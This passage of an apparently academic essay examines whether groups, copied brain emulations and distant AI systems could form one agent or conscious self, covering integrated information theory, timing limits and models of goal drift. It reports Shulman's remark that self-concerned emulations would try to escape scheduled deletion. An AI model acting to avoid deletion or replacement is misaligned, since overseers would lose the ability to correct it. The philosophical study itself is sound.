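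On Rovane's view, group agency also makes its members smaller agents. The thoughts that a professor contributes to the PhD programme belong to the department's point of view, and the professor's remaining thoughts make up an agent "somewhat smaller than human size". Pettit rejects this and holds that the human being always decides whether to act for the group. When people want something done by a member, Jones, they call on Jones, and afterwards they congratulate Jones. He adds that two people whose interests conflict can toss a coin or compete, but it makes no sense to imagine a person and a committee doing this inside one head. If Pettit is right, the unity of a group always depends on members who could stop cooperating.

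### Copies that can be replaced

Records and procedures have to hold a human group together because its members start out with different values. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman considered what would happen if the members started out the same. His subject is emulations, software that imitates particular human brains closely enough to do almost any of their work. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims, a narrower definition than the usual biological one.

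The operators of such a group choose an emulation with suitable motives and save its state. They can test copies exhaustively by staging situations and inspecting the copies' software. Then they run as many copies as they need, all starting with the same loyalties. The copies' different experiences would normally make their values diverge. To prevent this, the members agree in advance that each copy will run only for a limited time before the operators delete it and start a new one from the saved state.

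Replacing members with new copies refreshes the group without any conversation. A new copy on Mars agrees with a new copy on Earth because both come from the same file. If each planet has the file, restoring agreement takes only as long as loading it, however far apart the copies are. If copies took a month to drift too far apart, replacing them every week would be enough on both planets. Replacement also works when members would never have come to agree, because it removes them instead of persuading them.

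A weaker form of the argument from speed still holds in this example. Coordination time must still be shorter than drift time, and it is shorter here because distance no longer adds to it. The example refutes only the assumption that a widely spread group must be slow to coordinate.

Shulman acknowledges that emulations concerned mainly for themselves would try to escape deletion. Others might share the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that what matters in survival is the continuation of one's memories, character and intentions, rather than identity. On this view, being deleted and replaced by a copy made the night before might be no worse than forgetting a night's drinking. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds a working duplicate elsewhere. Slightly fewer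 thought that the person dies. Emulations that rejected Parfit's view might still accept deletion, as some soldiers accept death, for the sake of a cause that other copies would carry on.

Shulman expects such groups to be economically powerful. Their operators could save an emulation at its most alert, run a copy for a task of less than an hour, then delete it and start another equally fresh one. They could use the same technique to staff a police force or bureaucracy whose members never changed their loyalties. Shulman suggests rival countries could monitor a treaty with joint teams of copies, regularly resetting them to their saved states so that nobody could use what they had seen to plan an attack. He says such a police force could protect a liberal constitution, but warns that it could also make a totalitarian regime permanent.

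Replacement has a serious drawback, because deleting a copy erases what it has learned along with any drift. For long jobs, Shulman suggests saving a new state after the emulation has acquired the knowledge it needs. But the new state will also contain any change in values that came with the knowledge. If Earth and Mars each save new states, the group has two templates, which can drift apart as individual copies would have. To keep a single template, the group must send each update between the planets, so the delay matters again, but only as a limit on how fast the group can learn.

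The fresh copies would also share the same values, but not necessarily the same plans. A new copy on Mars that had heard about the ice might want to build a town, while its twin on Earth, which had not heard, still wanted telescopes. They would probably agree once both knew the facts, but one would first have to send the other a message. Their values may also change. Shulman expects competition to push groups towards changes that raise productivity but risk altering what their members care about.

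### A self or only an organisation

In *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, Kirk Ludwig, a philosopher of collective action, doubts that examples of successful teamwork reveal a group mind. He distinguishes thinking that several people do together from thinking that the group itself does, though he grants that a system made up of many thinkers could in principle be a thinker too. He criticizes a 2010 paper by Georg Theiner, Colin Allen and Robert Goldstone, which proposed that if a group carries out a process that would count as cognitive inside one person's head, the group is performing that cognitive process.

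In one of their examples, people walking between university buildings prefer short routes but also like to follow grass that others have worn down. Under the right conditions, the resulting network of paths is close to the shortest one that connects all the buildings, and finding the shortest is a hard mathematical problem. Ludwig replies that the walkers haven't solved it, because none of them had it as a goal. For any network that appeared, someone could describe a problem it solved. Similarly, a man who finds treasure while out for exercise has not solved the problem of how to pay off his mortgage. Ludwig takes the same view of the trails that ants and termites build.

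In another example, the players in a network each choose a colour, with the shared goal that no two neighbours match. They usually succeed, and do so more quickly when they can see only their immediate neighbours. A person working alone would need to plan and backtrack, but it doesn't follow that the group did. Ludwig shows this by applying the same reasoning to lifting a piano. A person who lifts a piano alone is the agent of the lifting, but when four people lift it, there is no fifth agent. "We lifted a piano" means that there was one event of the piano going up and that each of us was an agent of it. He analyses "We solved the crossword puzzle" in the same way.

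This is a good answer to Theiner and his colleagues, but List and Pettit's argument is not Ludwig's main concern in that paper, and the piano example is less effective against it. All four lifters want the piano to go up, while none of the worker-owners wants to give up the pay rise. Ludwig could reply that each worker accepted the procedure and contributed to its result, which makes each of them an agent of the decision even if nobody likes it. Ludwig's *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017) offers a deflationary account of this general kind. On this account, a corporation consists of roles whose functions people collectively accept, and whoever holds a role carries out part of its function through their own intentional actions. We can then talk about a corporation's lasting goals without assuming any agent beyond the people who successively fill the roles.

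Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, goes further and denies that groups are anything more than individuals who have synchronised their intentions. When majority votes contradict each other, she would say that the members have failed to form a group view, or that they need to relax some of the conditions on their voting procedure. It seems arbitrary to her to infer a group mind from this failure. She accepts that talking about groups saves effort, but compares it to thermodynamics, which summarises the behaviour of huge numbers of particles. The comparison may not help her, because a gas still has a temperature even though statistical mechanics can explain that temperature in terms of particles.

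The two sides disagree more about what to call events than about the events themselves. Pettit agrees that the members' attitudes determine the group's, and the sceptics can agree that a party keeps its promises for years with only occasional meetings. If the sceptics are right, the rival view shows only that an organisation can last without fast coordination, which nobody doubted, and its defenders still need to argue that such an organisation has a self.

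Pettit gives an argument based on the word "we". Someone could know that a person called PP believes one thing and that it implies another, but have no reason to change their own mind until they realised they were PP. Similarly, the members of a party could know that the party had promised not to raise taxes, but the promise would guide them only if they thought of it as something "we" had promised. So any group that keeps itself consistent needs members who take up its point of view when they act for it. This gives the group a kind of self-model, held by its members. They don't all have to think "we" at once, so the self-model can survive long delays. It fits the definition of a distributed self. A sceptic can still object that every thought about "us" belongs to some particular person.

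It's less clear whether Pettit thinks such a group is conscious. In 2003 he said that it has no perception, memory or sentience of its own, and he called such groups persons of a "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety". In his 2018 article "Consciousness Incorporated" he endorsed some form of group consciousness. Schwitzgebel reread that article for *Flavors of Group Consciousness* (2019) and could not tell exactly what Pettit was committed to about a group's stream of experience. He reports that Pettit hoped for a form substantial enough to interest philosophers without being too "challenging and mysterious".

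A group's ability to recognise its own commitments and answer for them might count as a mild form of consciousness, and it would not depend on fast coordination. If Pettit meant that groups have a stream of experience, he would disagree with List, who tentatively denies this. He would also have to explain how people who meet once a month could produce one.

### Responsibility and moral claims

A group may be responsible for what it does without having a unified self. Pettit treats persons as agents that can declare what they believe and intend and then be held to it. An opinion poll may find that the public wants lower taxes but more spending on defence and everything else. Nobody can accuse the public of breaking its word, because it never promised to be consistent. A political party does promise this, so its critics can fairly complain when it fails. The complaint would still make sense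 if the party's members had not spoken to each other for months, or if most of those who made the promise had left.

The worker-owners' case shows why people might want to hold the group itself responsible. If the protection against electrocution turns out to be useless, each worker can truthfully say that they opposed the sacrifice, so blaming only its supporters would mean blaming nobody. List and Pettit argue that critics should be able to condemn the badly organised group as well as any individuals who did wrong, partly to make the group change how it works.

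Spiegel tests this claim on Facebook, which US regulators fined about five billion dollars for violating users' privacy, above all in the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In her view, the difficulty of identifying the individuals responsible is practical and doesn't show that there was another culprit besides them. She also objects that nobody controls who ends up bearing the burden of the fine. An employee who knew nothing about the scandal may lose their job, or an uninvolved investor may lose money. This is a serious objection to treating the fine as deserved punishment, but it's weaker if the aim is to make the company change its procedures, because a fine could achieve that even if the company were nothing more than its people and their rules.

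Blame in the full moral sense may require more than procedures. *Phenomenal consciousness, collective mentality, and…* argues that collectives are not morally responsible in their own right because they have no minds, though individuals remain answerable for their own actions. If so, a court can still fine a company and customers can still demand that it keep its promises, but the company can't be guilty in the way a person can.

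Shulman's superorganisms would be harder to hold to account. By the time investigators identified a copy that had committed a crime, the operators might already have deleted it on schedule. A new copy made from the same saved state would have the same motives and might well do the same thing in the same situation, so it seems reasonable to direct any remedy at that state and those who use it. Threatening the members would achieve little, so an opponent would have to deter the group by threatening its shared aims. Shulman imagines a war in which retaliation would kill nine-tenths of the attacking side. A society of self-concerned individuals would regard this as a catastrophe, but a superorganism could replace its losses from saved copies and might consider them no worse than its everyday deletions.

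A group and its members can also have different moral claims. A committee that feels nothing can't suffer when its members dissolve it, although they and the people who rely on it may lose something. If emulations have experiences, deleting one could be a serious matter even if it had agreed beforehand and the superorganism continued unharmed. On Rovane's view, a philosophy department can be as much an agent as a professor. If being an agent is enough to deserve respect, a university that closed the department could wrong the department as well as its staff. Anyone who finds that absurd must either deny that the department is a real agent or hold that respect depends on something else, such as the capacity to feel.

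## What theories of consciousness say about timing

If a group's moral claims depend on whether it can feel, it matters whether slow links would prevent it from feeling. Theories of consciousness rarely set a limit in seconds, but most require certain events to belong to the same moment, so whether a group with slow links could feel depends on how long a moment can last.

### Integrated information theory

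The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed integrated information theory and later developed it with Christof Koch. The theory identifies consciousness with a physical system's power, as a whole, to affect its own future, measured by Φ (phi). In *What it might be like to be a group agent*, Kramer explains Φ as the information that a whole system produces beyond what its parts produce independently. Calculating Φ means finding the division of the system that loses the least information. If some division loses none, Φ is zero and the system as a whole is not conscious, though its parts may be.

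If two switches each copy the other's position once a second, someone who knows both positions can predict both positions a second later, which amounts to two bits of information. But someone who can see only one switch can't predict its next position at all, so in this simplified calculation the pair has two bits of integration. If each switch kept its own position instead, watching them separately would allow the same predictions as watching them together, and the pair would have no integration.

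If one switch is moved to Mars, each copy takes 22 minutes to arrive. Neither switch can then affect the other within a second, so the pair has no integration in steps of a second, but it has two bits again in steps of 22 minutes. Tononi and Koch appeal to experience to choose between such time grains. In a passage Kramer quotes, they hold that each experience has a definite grain in space and time and "flows at the speed it flows, neither faster nor slower". The theory therefore selects the grain at which integration is greatest. It has no equivalent of Watts's tenth of a second, and it allows a slow system to have slow experiences.

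Under Tononi's exclusion postulate, when one integrated system lies inside another, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. The Earth–Mars mind would therefore be conscious as a whole only if it integrated more information, at a grain of many minutes, than either half did at its own best grain. This condition is hard to meet because, while a signal crosses between the planets, each half goes through thousands of states that depend on its own earlier states but not yet on what the other half is doing.

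The exclusion postulate has odd consequences. Kramer reports the philosopher Ned Block's objection that if a tiny conscious creature replaced one of your neurons and did its job, either you or the creature would have to stop being conscious. Kramer adds that Tononi and Koch treat exclusion as an axiom and don't argue for it. Every experience may be definite, but several people can each have a definite experience of the same scene, so definiteness alone doesn't show that a system can contain only one subject.

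In *DMT and Integrated Information Theory* (2025), an interview transcript on organism.earth, Koch applies the postulate to joined brains by imagining his own connected to that of his interviewer, Hans Busstra. Once the Φ of the joined brains exceeded that of each brain alone, both men would vanish as subjects, and a new mind would see through four eyes and have two mouths. If engineers improved the connection gradually, the change from two subjects to one would still happen suddenly at that point.

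Schwitzgebel and Nelson doubted this kind of sharp boundary in the case of their ancillary mind. The theory also gives no usable figure for the delay at which the change would happen. Koch notes that the number of causal relations to examine grows faster than exponentially with the size of a network, so nobody can calculate Φ for two whole brains.

In Koch's view, faster links would not make a group of AI agents conscious if it runs on ordinary computers. He holds that digital machines as currently built will never be conscious, even if their software fully simulates a human brain. He thinks consciousness depends on how the physical components affect one another, which no program changes.

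### Companies and countries

List bases his tentative case against group consciousness on this theory, which he acknowledges is controversial. He accepts that a group can be conscious in the sense of being aware of things. The FBI, for example, can be aware of a piece of evidence if it has an explicit belief about that evidence which it can retrieve and report. But he doubts that there is anything it is like to be the FBI.

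Kramer sets out List's reasons for expecting groups to have a low Φ. Large organisations consist of fairly self-contained units that depend more on their own members than on other units. Much of the information processing happens inside individual heads. A group's central decision-making body would keep much of its function if a random process replaced one part of it. On its own, a low Φ gives groups a negligible degree of consciousness, like the one Tononi accepts for a camera. If the exclusion postulate is added, groups have none, because their members integrate far more information.

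The point about random replacement is the weakest. Kramer illustrates it with a board of nine directors, one of whom is replaced by a machine that votes at random. If the other eight were equally likely to vote either way, they would tie about 27 per cent of the time, and the machine would decide the vote. The board would usually keep working, but so does a brain when some of its neurons die, so this resilience can't be what separates boards from brains.

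List's other reasons are better, and they concern dependence more than speed. Faster links between a company's departments raise Φ only if they make what one department does next depend more on what the others are doing now. Replacing letters with instant messages would not make the company more integrated if its departments still ignored one another.

Schwitzgebel argued in 2015 that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. Kramer lays out his argument. Materialists think that consciousness comes from the way matter is organised, and most accept that rabbits are conscious. They should also accept that aliens who behave much as we do, but have very different bodies, are conscious. Some of these aliens might have their thinking spread throughout their bodies, and might be able to detach parts that stayed functionally integrated. Denying them consciousness just because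 of the gaps between their parts would be prejudice. A country also has scattered parts that process and exchange information. As List quotes him, Schwitzgebel thinks it probably meets any standard "liberal enough to include both small mammals and highly intelligent aliens".

The example of the alien with detached limbs is convincing because the alien still works as one creature, and that depends on speed. If each limb had to wait a day for signals from the others, the alien might be unable to catch food or hold a conversation, and we would have less reason to consider it a single mind. Schwitzgebel's conclusion therefore depends on whether the United States is more like the alien with quick signals or the one with slow ones. Its citizens think much faster than the country deliberates, so it is not slow throughout.

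A defender can reply that pace shouldn't matter if organisation is what matters. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out that models of digital computation count steps and ignore how long each step takes. It quotes a puzzle from Shiller, who asks whether an experience would stretch over 1,000 years if someone paused the computation midway for that long, or whether the subject would feel nothing in between. The paper also cites O'Ritchie and Klein, who argue for a richer notion of computation in which correct timing is part of the task. On their view, a country could perform all the right steps in the right order and still not perform the computation that a brain performs.

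Other replies to Schwitzgebel object that the country's parts are themselves conscious, and do not address speed. Hilary Putnam stipulated that nothing able to feel pain can have parts that separately feel pain. Kramer thinks this begs the question, since its only apparent purpose is to avoid results such as a swarm of bees in pain. François Kammerer offers a more sophisticated principle, but Kramer thinks that at best it excludes groups organised like the United States and leaves other everyday groups as candidates. The exclusion postulate of integrated information theory is the most principled version of this objection. Schwitzgebel nevertheless cites the theory to support his conclusion, and Kramer attributes this to Schwitzgebel using a looser notion of integration than Tononi's.

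Intuition probably can't settle the matter. List cites a study by Knobe and Prinz in which people were much more willing to say that groups have intentions than that they have feelings. Another study he cites suggests that this intuition varies between cultures. He also quotes Bryce Huebner, who finds a conscious mass of neurons, blood and bone just as hard to imagine as a conscious group.

### Broadcast to a global workspace

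The psychologist Bernard Baars set out global workspace theory in 1988. It holds that many specialised processes in the brain work unconsciously at the same time and compete for access to a shared workspace. When one succeeds, the workspace broadcasts its content to all the others, and we are conscious of whatever it is currently broadcasting. Bennett emphasises that the receiving processes must also respond to the content within the same window of time. A system with one workspace therefore needs its broadcasts to reach every part before new content replaces the old.

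If each half of the Earth–Mars mind had a new thought three times a second, Earth would have had almost 4,000 more thoughts by the time its broadcast reached Mars when the planets were farthest apart. The Martian half would receive a record of Earth's past thoughts, and the two would have separate workspaces.

The two halves could also share a workspace with a longer cycle, about 44 minutes, if both kept one content in place until each had received it and replied. The theory has no equivalent of the exclusion postulate, so a slow shared workspace could exist alongside a fast one on each planet. A country might have a shared workspace in the same way, but it would need more than a fast broadcast. A president's televised speech reaches millions of people within seconds, but it does little of what a workspace does if they hear it and carry on as before.

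### Chord and Arpeggio

Each of these theories needs a criterion for when several things belong to one moment. In *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time*, Bennett (2026) defines two possible criteria, Chord and Arpeggio. He treats a conscious moment as a set of ingredients, each a physical fact about the system, such as a pattern of firing neurons. Under Chord, all the ingredients must hold at one instant, like notes a pianist strikes together. Under Arpeggio, each ingredient need only occur at some point during the moment, like the same notes played in sequence. Bennett called them StrongSync and WeakSync in the first version of the paper.

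The difference lies in the order of two logical phrases. If *p* stands for an ingredient and *t* for an instant within the moment, the requirements are:

- **Chord:** ∃*t* ∀*p*. There is an instant at which every ingredient holds.
- **Arpeggio:** ∀*p* ∃*t*. For every ingredient there is an instant at which it holds, though the instants may differ.

In *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, Perrier and Bennett (2026) give an example with three ingredients: an AI agent's name, its role and a constraint on what it may do.

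| | Name | Role | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Active | – | – |
| Step 2 | – | Active | – |
| Step 3 | – | – | Active |

These steps could make up one conscious moment under Arpeggio, because every ingredient appears, but not under Chord, because no row contains all three. If each ingredient stayed active after it appeared, all three would be active at step 3, and the sequence would meet both requirements. But a machine that could keep only two ingredients active at once would never satisfy Chord, however quickly it switched between them. Bennett calls this limit the machine's concurrency capacity.

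Speed is therefore not enough for Chord. In *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness*, Bennett considers a language model running in a data centre, where signals go back and forth between machines in microseconds, so distance is no obstacle. But if the hardware updates only some of the model's components at each clock tick, the ingredients of a moment may never all be in place together. It is unclear how far this affects real computers, since none is perfectly sequential at the physical level.

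The same paper adds a requirement about distance. Two far-apart neurons could be in the right states at the same instant by coincidence, and Bennett sees no reason why that should make them part of one experience. He therefore requires the sites that hold the ingredients to exchange signals within the moment. If a moment lasts θ and signals travel at speed *v*, a signal can go out and come back only if the two sites are at most *v*θ/2 apart. That is also the largest possible size of the whole system if every site must exchange signals with every other. If each site exchanges signals only with a central hub, the system can be twice as wide, because two sites can lie on opposite sides of the hub. The general formula is

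*D* ≤ κ*v*θ,

where *D* is the system's diameter and κ is half the number of links between the two sites that are most links apart.

If signals travel at 10 metres per second and a moment lasts 20 milliseconds, the limit is 20 centimetres with a hub and 10 centimetres without one. A human brain is about 15 centimetres across, so it would need the hub or a longer moment. When the two halves of the Earth–Mars mind are farthest apart, a single moment would have to last at least 44 minutes.

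Bennett argues that a group can escape the limit by having longer moments only if the ingredients last long enough to belong to the same moment. He estimates that a detailed state of the cortex lasts only 10 to 100 milliseconds. A wish to build telescopes can last for years, so the Earth–Mars mind might have 44-minute moments made of such wishes. Under Chord, distance alone does not rule out such a mind, but that mind could not have anything like the experience of a passing sound. Bennett notes that choosing slower ingredients usually changes the kind of experience in question.

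The formula has a more serious weakness in κ. Bennett requires only that the sites form a connected network. In a chain of 1,001 sites where each exchanges signals only with its neighbours, the ends are 1,000 links apart and κ is 500. The chain could be 500 times as long as the hub system, even though its ends could not exchange signals within a single moment. To set a firm limit on size, Bennett needs an independent way to decide which parts of a mind must communicate directly.

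Chord also assumes that there is a fact about what happens at one instant throughout the system. Under special relativity, which events over planetary distances count as simultaneous depends on the observer. Two observers passing each other at 30 kilometres per second could disagree by about 0.13 seconds about which events on Earth and Mars were simultaneous. That difference matters for ingredients that last a twentieth of a second, though hardly for wishes that last for years.

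Sendall examines a more extreme case, in which part of a system lies beyond a boundary that signals can cross in only one direction, such as the edge of a black hole. The physics on each side can continue undisturbed, but no signal can make a round trip. The effective round-trip speed is therefore zero, and so is Bennett's limit. A one-way link would not help, however fast it was. If Mars could receive every signal from Earth but send none back, the two would not form one moment under Chord.

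Bennett supports Chord partly with brain experiments that link conscious perception to synchrony between distant regions, though he grants that they don't prove Chord. He also simulated sites that exchange signals with random delays. The chance of completing every exchange in time fell sharply when the time a signal needed to cross the system reached about one moment with a hub, or about half a moment when every pair had to exchange signals. Because he counted a moment as unified only if all the required exchanges finished, the simulation shows how sharp the limit would be if Chord were true, but it isn't evidence that Chord is true.

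### Liquid and solid brains

The choice between the postulates matters most for groups whose members move. A 2019 paper by Ricard Solé, Melanie Moses and Stephanie Forrest contrasts liquid brains with solid ones. As Bennett uses the terms, a liquid brain, such as an ant colony, computes through the movement of its members, while a solid brain has a lasting structure of connections.

An ant that walks at one centimetre per second takes about 17 minutes to cross a colony ten metres wide. Under Chord, this rules out a colony-wide moment made of fast events inside the ants' brains. A ten-metre colony does fit within the size limit if the moment is made of slower ingredients that can last for hours, such as scent trails or the share of ants out foraging. Bennett still doubts that such a colony would be conscious. He is unsure whether statistical facts about a colony hold at an instant the way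 a pattern of firing neurons does, or whether enough of them could hold at the same time.

Liquid brains, such as ant colonies, have the advantage of durability. Destroying a random half of a human brain would remove most of the ingredients of its current experience, but if half of an ant colony were crushed, many of its trails and its division of labour would survive, and the remaining ants would repair them. This fits the idea of a distributed self, but a colony's organisation could last a long time without the colony feeling anything.

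Bennett imagines a brain implant that exchanges signals with a nearby processor in 10 milliseconds. If a conscious moment lasts 20 to 50 milliseconds, the brain and processor could share one moment, provided the other conditions held. If the processor were so far away that the round trip took longer than a moment, there would be two agents taking turns.

Arpeggio would admit many more systems than Chord. Bennett argues that a river, a galaxy or an old rock might meet its timing condition, given a long enough window and a free choice of ingredients. He considers this a reason to prefer Chord. But his broader theory also requires a conscious system to distinguish the effects of its actions from other events, which a river doesn't do. With that requirement, Arpeggio might admit ant colonies and countries but not rivers, and its permissiveness would be a weaker objection.

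### A self that exists only in communication

Fitz's theory in *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025) comes closer than the others to the argument from speed, because it makes a group's self depend on continuous communication. The hypothesis in the title, which Bach and his collaborators promote, is that a computer could be conscious if it had the right functional organisation. Fitz conjectures that this organisation arises when many separate predictors try to understand one another. Their collective self, which he calls a "spirit", belongs to no single member and persists only while they keep their predictions aligned by exchanging messages.

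Fitz proposes to look for such a self in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules about their neighbours. Small neural networks would each learn to predict one region of the grid, at first in isolation. Researchers would then let neighbouring networks exchange compressed messages and check whether the networks together had come to represent themselves as a single agent. He lists quantities to measure, including how far the parts depend on one another, how many of their predictions concern other predictions, and how long their internal patterns last.

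Synchronisation here requires only that each network anticipate what the others expect, not that they all hold the same information. Fitz argues that perfect communication would prevent a collective self from forming. Networks that could read one another's complete states would not need to interpret messages, so they would never build models of one another or invent a shared language. If he is right, too much bandwidth can prevent a collective self from forming, as can too little. Watts, by contrast, expects that a wide enough connection would turn two brains into one self.

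Fitz reports no experiments. It is well established that the Game of Life can carry out any computation and that stable moving patterns arise in it. Fitz conjectures that communicating networks would form a model of themselves as one agent, that limited bandwidth would help them do so, and that the model would disappear if the messages stopped. His proposed experiment could test these three conjectures. It could not so easily test the further conjecture that such a model would be conscious, because a network might represent itself as a single agent without feeling anything.

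He also doesn't say how fast the messages must travel. Researchers could easily test this in the set-up by delaying every message by ten steps, then a hundred, and seeing when the collective model broke down. They could also vary how quickly the grid changed, to see whether the longest tolerable delay depended on it.

His account of silence is harder to interpret. He says that the collective self dissipates when its members stop communicating, but also that "the program resumes" when they start again. Something must therefore survive the gap, presumably the shared language that each member has learned. During a three-week blackout, the two halves of the Earth–Mars mind would each still have that language, and they could resume unless the language had changed too much. The blackout might then only suspend the collective self, much as dreamless sleep suspends a person's experience.

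## Mathematical models of drift and coordination

Whether two halves of a mind could resume after three weeks of silence depends on how far their goals drifted in that time. A simple model shows how drift, delay and message frequency combine. The model is only an illustration, and its drift rates are invented because nobody has measured how fast a group mind's goals would drift.

### A centre and a distant part

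Suppose each part's goal is a single number, a score for how much more it values a town than telescopes. The score moves up or down at random each day. Because many of the moves cancel out, the typical distance from the starting point grows only with the square root of time. The variance, or average squared distance, is easier to follow because it grows in proportion to time. Let *s*² be the variance added per day. If *s*² is 0.01, the score typically moves by 0.1 in a day and by 1 in a hundred days.

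A centre sends its current score to a distant part every *T* days, and each message takes *L* days to arrive. The part then drops its own score and adopts the one in the message. The gap between the two is widest just before the next message arrives. By then the centre has wandered for *T* + *L* days since it sent the last message, and the part has wandered for *T* days since it received it. They wander independently, so the variances add up to

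*s*²(2*T* + *L*).

If the group can tolerate a variance of 0.25 (a typical gap of half a point) and *s*² is 0.01, then 2*T* + *L* must stay under 25 days.

Without any messages, the variance of the gap would reach 0.25 after 12.5 days, so that is the group's drift time. The argument from speed requires coordination to take less time than this, which is slightly too strict in this model. A daily message that takes 20 days to arrive keeps the variance at 0.22, even though the delay is longer than the drift time. Only the centre's wandering during those 20 days adds to the variance, because the message overwrites whatever the part does before it arrives.

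Delay also separates the parts from the centre more than from one another. Two colonies equally far from the centre receive the same outdated version of its goal at the same moment. They then drift for *T* days, so the variance between them is at most 2*s*²*T*, however far they are from the centre.

Engineers have studied close relatives of this model. In *Remote Estimation of the Wiener Process over a Channel with Random Delay*, Sun, Polyanskiy and Uysal-Biyikoglu (2017) considered a receiver that tracks a random walk through messages that queue and arrive late. They proved that it is better to wait until the value has moved by a certain amount than to send a new message as soon as the last one arrives. A message sent at once would usually contain little new information and could delay a more useful one.

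A fuller version, *Sampling of the Wiener Process for Remote Estimation over a Channel* (2017), relates this problem to the "age of information", the time since the sender produced the newest update that the receiver has. In the model above, the age peaks at *T* + *L*. If the centre wrote only when its goal had moved far enough, the part could infer from a week without messages that little had changed. But when the Sun can block the link, the silence might also mean that a message had failed to get through.

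### From Mars to the nearest star

With one message a day, delays within the solar system hardly matter. Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, is now one light-day from Earth (Gohd, 2026, *1 light-day from Earth! NASA's Voyager 1 probe hits huge milestone*). Even a part of the group that far away would be well within the limit. The nearest star, Proxima Centauri, is 4.25 light-years away (NASA, *Our Nearest Celestial Neighbor*).

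| Location of the part | One-way delay | Variance just before a refresh |
|---|---|---|
| Mars at its farthest | 22 minutes | 0.02 |
| Voyager 1 | 1 day | 0.03 |
| Greatest tolerable distance | 23 days | 0.25 |
| Proxima Centauri | 1,552 days | 15.5 |

At Proxima Centauri the variance is 62 times what the group can tolerate. Sending messages more often would barely help, because even a continuous stream would remove only two days of the 1,554-day delay. The group could hold together only if *s*² were below about 0.00016. Its goals would then typically move by a quarter of a point in a year, instead of nearly two points.

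On Mars, the danger comes from gaps between messages. A gap counts twice in the formula because both sides drift during it, so the longest tolerable gap is about 12.5 days. NASA stopped sending commands to its Mars fleet for two weeks in November 2023, while the Sun was between Earth and Mars. In the model, a gap of that length gives a variance of 0.28, just over the limit.

The variance depends heavily on the choice of radio. According to McBrayer and colleagues, high-frequency Ka-band signals become unreliable within about 1 degree of the Sun. Mars spends an average of 2.9 days that close, and the variance would reach 0.06. The Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter's operators suspended communications within 3 degrees, where Mars spends an average of 19.6 days, and the variance would reach 0.39. A relay around the Sun would avoid the gap in communication.

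*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) also compares delay with drift, but without a formula. It argues that colonies cannot share a single culture once signals take much longer to travel between them than cultures take to evolve. It adds that distance makes coercion harder, a factor the model omits. The paper uses "supercivilization" for many separate cultures that resemble one another only because of their common origin.

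That resemblance could last a long time. *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI* (2017) predicts "extreme cultural drift" among settlements without low-latency contact, but with much still inherited from their founders. The founders' influence also persists in the random walk. A score is as likely to rise as to fall, so the founders' goal remains the best single guess at what any colony wants, although the guess becomes less reliable every year.

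In the most extreme case, no reply can ever arrive. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, considered a civilisation that spreads from galaxy to galaxy while the universe expands. If it spreads faster than about 26 per cent of the speed of light, colonies in most of the volume it finally occupies can never send a signal home, so the inhabitants of the home galaxy can never take account of what those colonies want.

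### Agreement without constancy

Many groups have no centre. Suppose that *N* parts all wander at random but are also pulled towards their average at a rate *k*, much as ants blend their individual odours into a colony smell. Each part's deviation from the average then settles at a variance of

*s*²(1 − 1/*N*)/(2*k*).

This is a special case of a general formula for networks in *Network Coordination and Synchronization in a Noisy Environment with Time Delays* (Hunt, Szymanski and Korniss, 2012). With ten parts, an *s*² of 0.01 and a pull of 1 per day, the variance is 0.0045. The parts therefore stay in close agreement for as long as the pull lasts.

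The average, however, has nothing to hold it in place. The upward pulls on some parts exactly balance the downward pulls on others, so random changes still move the average, and after *t* days its variance is

*s*²*t*/*N*.

The strength of the pull does not appear in this formula. For the ten parts, the variance reaches 0.25 after 250 days and 3.65 after ten years, when the typical shift is 1.9 points. A group that set out to build telescopes could end up unanimously in favour of a town, with no discovery or argument behind the change. Since all the parts share the change, it doesn't count as drift. This matters little for a single stream of experience, but a group with lasting goals needs those goals to stay stable as well as shared.

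A larger group changes more slowly if its parts drift independently. With a thousand parts, the average takes 68 years to reach a variance of 0.25. But if a tenth of each part's daily variance came from influences common to all of them, such as the same news, the average would reach that variance in about 248 days. Shared influences help a group to agree, but they also make it easier for the group as a whole to change.

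One member with a fixed goal can keep the group's goal from drifting. Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that if a single agent never changes its value, all the others will eventually match it. If two such leaders disagree, consensus is impossible. But this method makes one member's goal the group's goal, which is hard to describe as a self that belongs to the whole group.

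### A fixed charter

A written charter can also keep the parts' goals close together, without a leader. Suppose each part keeps a copy and resets its goal to the charter's every *T* days. Just before a reset, each part's goal differs from the charter's with variance *s*²*T*, and the goals of two parts that reset at the same time differ from each other with variance 2*s*²*T*. This variance doesn't depend on the delay *L*, so with daily resets it is 0.02 whether the parts are on Mars or at Proxima Centauri. Replacing members from saved copies, as Shulman proposed, works the same way.

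The parts might not even need to consult a document. If each has a built-in tendency to return to the same goal at a rate *r*, the variance between them levels off at *s*²/*r*. With the figures used so far, a pull of 4 per cent a day keeps the variance within the limit indefinitely, even if the parts never communicate. How much communication a group needs therefore depends on how its members behave without it.

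The drawback is that no new goal can spread. If the ice leads the Martian half to favor the town, that half's next reset erases the change. As with Shulman's saved states, an amendment would have to reach every part. If Earth adopted its own amendment immediately, a colony at Proxima Centauri would follow the old charter for another 4.25 years.

Earth could avoid this by giving each amendment a starting date five years ahead, so that every copy changed at the same time. The parts would then always agree about the charter, but they would be acting on goals at least five years old. They would also need a rule for conflicting amendments sent from different places.

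### Corrections that arrive too late

In the first model, delay leaves a disagreement uncorrected for longer. When parts adjust to one another continuously, delay can also make the disagreement grow. Suppose one part's score is too high and another's is too low, and each adjusts towards the other using old information. By the time they learn that their scores have met, both have overshot. They turn back, but again too late. If the delay is short, each overshoot is smaller than the last, but if it is long enough, each one is larger.

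Olfati-Saber and Murray (2004), in *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays*, found exactly where the change occurs. If *x*ᵢ is the goal of part *i*, *a*ᵢⱼ is the weight of its link to part *j* and τ is the delay, each part follows the rule

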